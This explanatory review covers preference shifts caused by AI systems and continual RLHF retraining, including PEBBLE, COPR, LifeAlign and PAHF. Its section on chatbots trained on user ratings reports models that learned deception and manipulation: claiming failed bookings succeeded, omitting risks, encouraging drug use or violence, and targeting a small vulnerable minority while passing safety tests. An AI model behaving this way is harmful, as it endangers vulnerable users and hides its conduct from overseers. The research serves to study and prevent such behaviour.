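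A recommender trained with reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove its users' tastes to a single point, and a myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, which the researchers used as a stand-in for having no recommender, users' tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

The researchers also trained a neural network to predict such shifts before a recommender is released. It learned to estimate each user's next preferences from records of what users had seen and chosen. They then used it to simulate how those users would respond to a new recommender. The predictions were almost as good as those from a model given the true rules of preference change. With real users, this method would require records from many different recommenders, because a new one may lead people into situations that the old data doesn't cover.

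To penalise unwanted shifts, they compared each user's preferences under the recommender, $u_t$, with a set they considered safe, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$, such as the user's preferences under random recommendations. If the user chooses item $x_t$ at time $t$, the penalty is

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Each term is the extra value the user places on the item because of the shift. Suppose the assistant has turned its readers into skimmers who value a short reply at 1.5, when they would otherwise have valued it at 0.5. Each short reply then adds 1 to the penalty. The measure is one-sided because a policy that made people enjoy its output less than they otherwise would gets a negative penalty.

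By the researchers' measure, the recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still generated engagement. The users' tastes changed according to a formula from earlier research, so the experiment can show that training will exploit a way of shifting tastes if one exists, but not how easily real tastes shift. The researchers noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice.

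### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test with a language model. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used a method called KTO, which can learn from ratings of single conversations instead of comparisons between two replies. There were four kinds of conversation:

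| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
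| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward good advice and only a minority reward harmful support. Even when this minority was just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else properly. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll (2024) gives the example of Pedro, a simulated user whose methamphetamine addiction is recorded in the chatbot's memory.

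Someone checking the model could easily miss this. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harm but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

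Only the advice conversations resemble Bob's case, because the model's words changed what the user did, and the result changed how the user rated the rest of the conversation. The researchers had programmed the harmful choice to feel good, and they call this setup unrealistic. In the other settings, the model exploited wishes and blind spots that users already had. Each therapy conversation contained only one reply, so the user's preferences had no time to shift.

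The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a model trained on ratings can learn to find people whose ratings reward harm, and weaker evidence that it will cause people to rate that way. Targeting may also have been easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had a language model write background details implying that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o suggests that the basic incentive also exists outside simulations.

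### Evidence that AI changes people's views

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in July 2026, cites several experiments on whether AI can change what real people think. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, given basic demographic information about its opponent, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

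Costello and colleagues' result is the reverse of Bob's story, and many people would welcome it. As the paper describes them, these experiments measured how models affect people, but they didn't train a policy on people's feedback and then check whether it had changed the preferences behind that feedback. Nobody yet has direct evidence from real users of the complete DR-MDP loop, in which a policy shifts preferences and training then rewards it for doing so.

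### When an assistant holds its users back

An assistant can influence its users without gaining anything from it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values from their past behaviour and reflects those values back to them. As circumstances change, the assistant keeps reminding its user of the values they used to hold.

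Write $V$ for a user's values, $M$ for the assistant's estimate of them, and $E$ for the values that would suit current circumstances. Leaving out social influence and random variation, the model is

$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

The dots stand for rates of change. The user moves towards the assistant's estimate at a rate set by $\alpha$ and towards current circumstances at a rate set by $w$. The assistant updates its estimate at the rate $\lambda$. The paper's term for $\alpha$ is "alignment strength", but in these equations $\alpha$ measures how strongly the assistant influences its user.

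Suppose circumstances drift at a steady speed $v$. In the long run, the user and the estimate drift at the same speed, with the estimate $v/\lambda$ behind the user. The assistant therefore pulls the user back with a force of $\alpha v/\lambda$. To keep moving at speed $v$, the user must lag far enough behind circumstances to overcome this pull, which gives

$$\text{user's lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

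With the paper's default settings of $v = 0.002$, $w = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the lag is 0.04 without the assistant's influence, 0.08 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.24 with $\alpha = 0.5$. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduces the last figure to 0.08, so an assistant that updates quickly adds much less lag.

The gap between user and assistant is $v/\lambda$, or 0.02, no matter how strong the influence is. In the model, people use an assistant less when they notice a mismatch with their own values, but a gap of 0.02 still leaves usage at 99.8%. A developer who checked only how well assistants matched their users would see no difference between the population with a lag of 0.04 and the one with a lag of 0.24. The paper calls this a trust trap. Sycophancy would make the trap worse by hiding the mismatch that remains.

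Simulations of 1,000 users gave similar results. Stronger influence left people further behind when circumstances drifted and slowed their recovery when circumstances changed suddenly. After one extreme shock, a population with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovered quickly, while one with $\alpha = 0.5$ was still badly adapted when the 150-step run ended. "Lock-in" is a strong word for this, because everyone would eventually catch up if circumstances stopped changing. According to the equations, the gap halves about every 14 steps without the assistant's influence, every 32 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and every 89 with $\alpha = 0.5$.

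Slow adaptation can also spread from people to institutions. When shared norms partly follow what the population already believes, users who lag behind slow the norms down, in what the paper calls double stagnation. If $\kappa$ measures how strongly norms follow the population, the speed of change falls from $v$ to

$$\frac{v}{1 + \dfrac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

With $\kappa = 0.05$ and the other default settings, norms change at half the original speed when the assistants have no influence, a third of the original speed when $\alpha = 0.1$, and a seventh when $\alpha = 0.5$.

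The paper also warns of normative mode collapse, in which distinct communities converge on values that suit none of them. If one group would do best at +1 and another at −1, strong social ties pull both towards 0. When circumstances are stable, this collapse comes entirely from social influence, because each personal assistant's estimate catches up with its user and the assistant stops influencing them. In another version of the model, developers give every assistant the same values, which erodes the differences between groups even when social ties are weak.

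The paper proposes reducing the assistant's influence whenever the user's values fall behind their circumstances. The assistant should also update its estimate faster during these periods, or it will later pull the user back towards their old values. To do this, it would need to know how far the user's values are from those that suit current circumstances. The paper acknowledges that a real system would have to rely on proxies.

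The model uses no data from real people, and its assumptions largely determine its main conclusion. In it, an assistant can only pull its user towards the past, and moving with circumstances counts as an improvement. The researchers point out that some shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an assistant anchored to older values might then protect its users.

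### Governing influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences and that such influence isn't bad in itself. They draw on research suggesting that people have several layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values, and form them partly by acting and using tools. Even asking people what they want can shape the answer. Developers should therefore decide how much influence, and what kind, is acceptable.

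They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, since inaction always passes its test. This is fair for Bob and Diana, but not for Charlie, where ParetoUD chooses to influence him. Instead, Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints. Applying them to Bob shows how they differ:

| Constraint | What it requires | Does it protect Bob? |
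|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values | Only if his new beliefs clash with his other commitments |
| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't reject the outcome when looking back | No, because the converted Bob approves |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | Yes, if the limits are tight enough |
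| Epistemic integrity | The system doesn't make the factual beliefs behind preferences less accurate | Yes |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open | Only if the system is unsure |

A policy that satisfies all five constraints would leave Bob alone, mainly because conspiracy theories are false. The constraints could also allow the trainer to nudge Diana, who would approve afterwards and wouldn't have to believe anything untrue. This improves on the eight objectives, whose numbers can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

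When no factual belief is at stake, much more depends on bounded influence. Turning patient readers into skimmers need not involve any false belief, and the skimmers may be perfectly content. Kanwal and Tran would compare the readers' preferences under the policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$ and require

$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

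where $d$ is a measure of distance and $B$ is the permitted total. A second limit applies to the distance at any one step. They leave $d$, $B$ and the baseline open. For a tutoring system, they suggest that a human tutor may be a better baseline than no help at all.

These choices determine what the constraint allows. A large $B$ would permit almost anything, and a small one would rule out most teaching. If a developer applied the formula to the average user, a policy that pushed half its users towards one extreme and half towards the other could pass, because the average wouldn't change. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point and haven't tested it on a trained system.

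### Welcome change and manipulation

People often go to school, see a therapist or hire a trainer partly because they want to change what they care about. Kanwal and Tran add that some existing preferences come from addiction, misinformation or discrimination, and that a rule against interfering with preferences would preserve the harm. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people in ways they couldn't have foreseen. An assistant that held people to their present values might keep them from such experiences.

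But almost any manipulator could claim to be helping people improve. People's later approval of a change is weak evidence that it was an improvement, since successful manipulation can produce approval too. The developer may also profit from the change it calls an improvement. Carroll and colleagues point out that even a system designed purely for its users' benefit would face these problems, and that commercial pressure adds to them.

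Asking for consent beforehand avoids part of the difficulty. If Diana signed up for a trainer that would nudge her when she was tired, her objection on the sofa carries less weight, whereas Bob never asked anyone to convert him. But people can also change their minds about what they agreed to. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would hold her to a preference she may have had good reason to give up, but obeying would make her original instruction useless, since she gave it for exactly this situation. And if the assistant has spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health because that got better ratings, it has partly caused her new request.

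## Retraining repeatedly without losing what still holds

After a developer decides whose preferences should count, the system still has to learn them over many rounds of feedback. Each round changes the reward model and then the policy, and either change can undo something earlier rounds got right.

### Why the target moves when people don't

Suppose users consistently prefer the assistant's long replies by a reward difference of 1. In the first round the developer has only 20 comparisons, and long replies win 12 of them, so the best-fitting reward difference is log(12/8), or 0.41. A few rounds later there are 200 comparisons, long replies have won 146, and the estimate is 0.99. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.2$, the policy's target multiplies the odds of a long reply by about 8 under the first estimate and about 144 under the second, even though the users' preferences haven't changed.

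A retrained policy also writes unfamiliar replies, which the reward model may misjudge until people have compared them.

Retraining the reward model causes trouble for off-policy algorithms, which keep learning from behaviour that earlier versions of the policy produced. Each stored item keeps the score it got from the reward model in use at the time. On-policy algorithms learn only from fresh behaviour, so they have few outdated scores. According to *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), this is why Christiano and colleagues chose two on-policy algorithms, TRPO and A2C, when they trained deep networks on human comparisons in 2017. These algorithms need much more experience, however, and therefore more feedback.

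PEBBLE reuses stored experience but rescores all of it whenever the system refits the reward model. Lee and colleagues tested it on simulated robots, with a program in place of the human teacher. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE learned three walking and running tasks as well as the same algorithm given the true reward. Their updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did worse than its own algorithm given the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Some of PEBBLE's advantage comes from letting the robot explore before anyone gives feedback. But in a separate test on a four-legged robot, rescoring alone significantly improved performance.

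Rescoring replaces the scores from old reward models, but it doesn't remove old human judgements. PEBBLE keeps every comparison and fits each new reward model to the full set. If people have changed their minds, the new scores will still reflect both their old and new preferences.

### What to carry into the next round

Iterated RLHF repeats the whole training cycle, collecting fresh comparisons of the latest policy's replies each time. Developers do this partly to prevent over-optimisation, in which the policy's reward model scores keep rising while the quality people would see levels off and then falls.

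Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process. In each round, a small language model wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters played the human judge, which allowed the researchers to measure true quality. The policy trained against a much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters, that had learned from the judge's choices. They compared several ways of carrying work from one round to the next:

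| What to carry over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round's, a sample from all rounds, or all of them | Using all of them worked best |
| Reward models | The latest, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one with averaged parameters | Little difference |
| Starting policy | The original supervised model, the latest policy, or a blend of the last round's starting and final policies | The supervised model was most reliable |

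The supervised model had learned only from example answers, before any feedback. When each round continued from the latest policy instead, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blended policies improved steadily, but blending couldn't repair the runs that had over-optimised badly.

By the fourth round, pooling all the comparisons provided four times as much data as the latest round alone. A sample the size of one round, drawn from all four, did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than its variety. With a larger reward model of 160 million parameters, taking the average or lowest score from all the reward models worked almost as well as pooling the data. Most methods improved little after the third round, and every method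 still showed some over-optimisation.

The judge in these experiments never changed its preferences, so the advice to keep all the data applies only when people's preferences are stable too. Restarting from the supervised model should still help after a change, because the new policy doesn't carry over behavior from earlier rounds. The developer could combine restarting with a forgetting factor. However, a restarted policy learns only from the comparisons that remain, so discarding old comparisons about contracts could also lose the contract explanations.

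### Forgetting and conflict

Retraining on all the data takes a lot of compute, and old data may no longer be available. Several methods therefore update the existing policy on new comparisons and try to protect what it has already learned. Knowing what these methods should protect makes them easier to judge.

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models keep learning, distinguishes forgetting from conflict. A model forgets when a behaviour that used to meet people's requirements gets worse. Conflict arises when two norms apply at once and no reply can satisfy both. The survey concludes that most methods address only forgetting, and it found no dedicated benchmark for conflicting norms.

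A new preference can add to the old ones. If users start to want sources for medical claims, the assistant can provide them and still explain contracts in full, so if it stops explaining contracts in full, that is forgetting. When users switch from long to short replies, the new preference replaces the old one, and the assistant should lose the old habit. If half the users want short replies and half still want long ones, training in a different order won't resolve the disagreement. Someone has to decide which preference takes priority, or when each should apply.

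A method that treats every loss as forgetting will defend the long replies along with the contract explanations.

### What CPPO, COPR and LifeAlign protect

*CPPO* (Zhang et al., 2024) extends the PPO algorithm with weights that determine whether each training example mainly improves the policy or mainly reinforces past learning. Zhang et al. report that CPPO beat strong continual-learning methods, though a later test was less favourable.

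*COPR* (2024) fixes target probabilities instead. For each prompt, it takes a set of replies that people have ranked and calculates how likely each should be relative to the others:

$$P_t^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y)\,e^{r_t(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{t-1}(y')\,e^{r_t(y')/\beta}}$$

Here $\pi_{t-1}$ is the policy after the previous task, and the reward $r_t$ comes from the ranking. With two replies, the better one gets a reward of 0.5 and the worse one gets −0.5. If the previous policy was equally likely to write either reply and $\beta = 1$, the target probability of the better reply is 73%.

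The system stores about 5% of each task's examples. During each later task, it penalises the policy for being further from the old targets than it was when that task began, and keeps increasing the penalty while the policy exceeds that limit. Replaying the same pair many times can push the better reply's probability towards 100% under DPO, but not here, because the target stays at 73%.

In the main test, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters learned three tasks in turn: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising forum posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. COPR's average final score was 0.774 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.758 for DPO with replayed examples and about 0.786 for retraining on all the data. Removing the limits that protect old targets lowered COPR's score to 0.700.

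COPR forgot about as much as DPO with replay. Backward transfer is the average change in a model's scores on earlier tasks between first learning them and the end of training. It was −0.029 for COPR and −0.024 for DPO, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. COPR's higher average therefore came from learning the tasks better initially.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, protect earlier learning in three ways. They mix stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. They also reduce the pressure on comparisons that the model has already learned. If $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the choice a person made, the loss changes from DPO's $-\log p$ to

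$$-(1-p)^2 \log p$$

A comparison pushes the policy about 3% as hard as under DPO at $p = 0.9$, 60% as hard at $p = 0.5$, and 122% as hard at $p = 0.1$.

The third safeguard adjusts the change that each task makes to the model's parameters. LifeAlign first removes the small components of this change, which it treats as noise. It then halves the part that lies along the same directions as earlier changes and keeps the rest. If all earlier training moved the parameters along the first of two axes, a new change of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.3, 0.8).

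The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six datasets in turn, covering conversation, question answering, helpfulness, harmlessness, safety and truthfulness. They averaged two measures of overlap with reference answers and a score from a language model acting as judge:

| Method | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Training on each dataset in turn | 22.3 | −13.4 |
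| CPPO | 25.9 | −8.4 |
| Replaying stored examples | 32.2 | −4.5 |
| LifeAlign | 37.7 | +0.9 |
| Training on all six together | 38.0 | – |

Halving the overlapping changes, together with removing noise, helped most. On the judge's score alone, replay reached 49.1. The new loss raised this to 51.8, the parameter step to 55.6, and the two together to 57.4. The developers of a rival method re-implemented CPPO for this comparison, so its poor result may not represent CPPO at its best.

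### When the old preference no longer applies

The tests of COPR and LifeAlign mostly measure how well a model learns new tasks alongside old ones. Neither method was tested on a task where people later reverse their choices, and the same safeguards could do harm in that case.

Suppose every stored comparison favours long replies, every new one favours short replies, and there is one old comparison for every five new ones. DPO would settle on an 83% probability that a user prefers the short reply, while LifeAlign's loss would settle on about 65%. As the model learns the new preference, the new comparisons lose most of their influence on training, while the old ones gain influence because the model starts to get them wrong. LifeAlign may also halve the parameter change that would correct the old habit, because an exact reversal lies along the same line as the original change.

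COPR has a similar weakness, since its stored targets would hold the policy close to the long replies. With either method, the developer could delete replaced preferences from the store before training. But that requires knowing which preferences people have replaced, and neither method identifies them.

### The KL penalty as an anchor

The KL penalty is a simpler safeguard that most developers already use. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that it also preserves variety. Without it, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring reply, even if a large minority of people preferred another.

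But the penalty can't correct an outdated reward. Suppose users have switched to short replies, while the reward model still rates long ones higher by 1. The reference policy writes long replies 90% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the trained assistant writes them 99.9% of the time, and with $\beta = 1$, 96% of the time. A very strong penalty brings the figure back to about 90%, but no value of $\beta$ brings it lower.

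With repeated training, the developer also has to choose which policy to use as the reference. They can keep the original throughout or replace it with the latest policy after every round. If the reward model has caught up with the change and $\beta = 1$, the share of long replies develops like this:

| Reference policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
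| Latest | 77% | 55% | 31% | 14% |

Updating the reference lets the assistant follow a lasting change, but it also lets the reward model's errors build up. If the reward model overrates flattering replies by 0.5 in every round, a fixed reference limits the increase in their odds to a factor of 1.6. With a moving reference, the factor reaches 7.4 after four rounds. This may partly explain why continuing from the latest policy worked so badly for Wolf and colleagues, whose policies started each new round further from the supervised model.

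A moving reference also gives the policy a long memory. If each round reaches the best policy for its reward model, the odds of a long reply after $K$ rounds satisfy

$$\log(\text{odds}_K) = \log(\text{odds}_0) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta R_k$$

where $\Delta R_k$ is the reward for a long reply minus the reward for a short one in round $k$. Every past round counts equally, however old it is. With weekly rounds, five weeks at +1 and five at −1 cancel out, and the assistant ends up writing long replies 90% of the time again. The developer would get the same result by pooling all ten weeks of comparisons, even if each reward model had used only that week's data.

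### Storing preferences outside the weights

All these methods store preferences in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so changing one preference can disturb others. *Controllable AI* describes weight updates as the slowest form of feedback on a model, and argues that training can't anticipate every user and situation. PAHF, the system in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, stores preferences in a separate memory instead.

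PAHF's memory consists of short notes in ordinary language. When a user gives an instruction, the agent looks up the most relevant notes. If the instruction is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks a question before acting and saves the answer. The user can also correct the agent afterwards. A language model then decides whether the correction contains a preference worth keeping. If it does, the agent rewrites a similar note or, if there isn't one, adds a new note.

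In the paper's example, Kate tells a household robot that her favourite drink is Coke. When it brings her a Coke while she is sleepy, she explains that she prefers tea at those times. That adds an exception without changing her usual choice. Later she wants coffee when she is sleepy, and this preference replaces the one for tea.

Questions and corrections deal with different problems. An agent can ask when its notes contain no answer, but an outdated note gives it no reason to ask, so only a correction can reveal the change. For $T$ tasks, the paper shows that the expected number of mistakes is at most of the order

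$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

where $K$ is the number of times preferences change, $\gamma$ is the share of tasks that are ambiguous, and the agent asks up to $k$ questions with $m$ equally informative answers each. With 1,000 tasks, three changes, 200 ambiguous tasks and two four-way questions, this is about 16 mistakes, leaving out constants. Without corrections, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to $T$. The proof assumes that one correction is enough after each change. A user who changes ten habits at once may have to correct all ten.

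The researchers tested PAHF with simulated users, 40 in a household robot task and 20 in an online shop. The agent learned each user's preferences and then took a test without any feedback. The researchers next changed the preferences, let the agent learn again and gave it a second test. These are the percentages of tasks completed correctly:

| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
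|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory, both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household task, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It relied on its old notes and rarely asked about them. The same agent did much better in the shop, although it still fell well short of the agents that received corrections.

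After preferences changed, asking questions as well as receiving corrections made no clear difference in the household task and added about three percentage points in the shop. The questions were more useful at the start, when they prevented mistakes the user would otherwise have had to correct.

The corrections in these tests were unusually easy to learn from. In the shop, a program told the agent exactly which feature of a product had made it unsuitable. A real customer may return the product without saying why, or keep it and say nothing.

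### When developers move the target

Developers also change the target deliberately. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In one revision, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI endorsed open discussion of controversial subjects and gave default guidance on tone and formatting. It revised the document again in October 2026.

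Such revisions can make stored comparisons out of date immediately, even if no user has changed their mind. Suppose raters were told to prefer replies that avoid a controversial topic, and the new rules favour a balanced discussion of it. The raters' old choices were correct at the time, but replaying them to prevent forgetting would now train the model to avoid the topic, against the new rules.

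Deliberate changes to the rules are easier to handle than drift, because the developer knows when they happened and what they affect. The developer can relabel the comparisons that the new rules affect and keep the rest, instead of reducing the weight of all old data. The list of revisions also shows where the next version of the model should behave differently and where it should stay the same.

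### Measuring consistency between versions

Chen and colleagues describe two measures of retention that developers could apply to successive versions of a model. Let $a_{k,i}$ be version $k$'s score on test $i$, let $f_i$ be the version that first learned the behaviour in that test, and let $T$ be the latest version. For $n$ tests of earlier behaviour,

$$\text{Forgetting rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\max_{f_i \le k < T} a_{k,i} - a_{T,i}\right), \qquad \text{Backward transfer} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(a_{T,i} - a_{f_i,i}\right)$$

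Suppose the assistant learned two behaviours in version 1, and only one of them is still wanted:

| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a contract in full (still wanted) | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Answers simple questions at length (replaced) | 85 | 80 | 10 |

The forgetting rate is 47.5 points and the backward transfer is −42.5, but most of this loss is intentional. For contract explanations alone, the forgetting rate is 20 and the backward transfer is −10. The forgetting rate is stricter because it compares version 3 with the best earlier version, not just the first.

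Developers should therefore decide which behaviours users still want before calculating either measure, and test separately whether replaced behaviours have disappeared. They also need to check the final scores, because a method may forget little only because it learned little. This happened in Li and colleagues' experiments, where a method called L2P had the best backward transfer, at +1.9, but the lowest final score, at 18.8.

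An average can also hide changes that matter to individual users. If one version passes 900 of 1,000 tests and the next passes 910, the new version may pass 70 tests that the old one failed and fail 60 that the old one passed. Someone who relied on one of those 60 behaviours would notice the loss, so developers should count new failures separately.

Random variation makes it harder to compare versions of an assistant. An assistant that writes long replies 77% of the time will give one long and one short reply 35% of the time when someone asks it the same question twice. With only one reply per version, a developer would see many apparent changes even if the versions were identical. Collecting several replies to each prompt from each version lets the developer compare how often each one behaves in a certain way.

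The people or models that score the replies can change too. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI began testing how well its models follow the Model Spec, using a range of prompts and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. If the scoring rules change between versions, their results aren't directly comparable. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old version's replies and having the same judges score old and new replies together, without telling them which version wrote each one.
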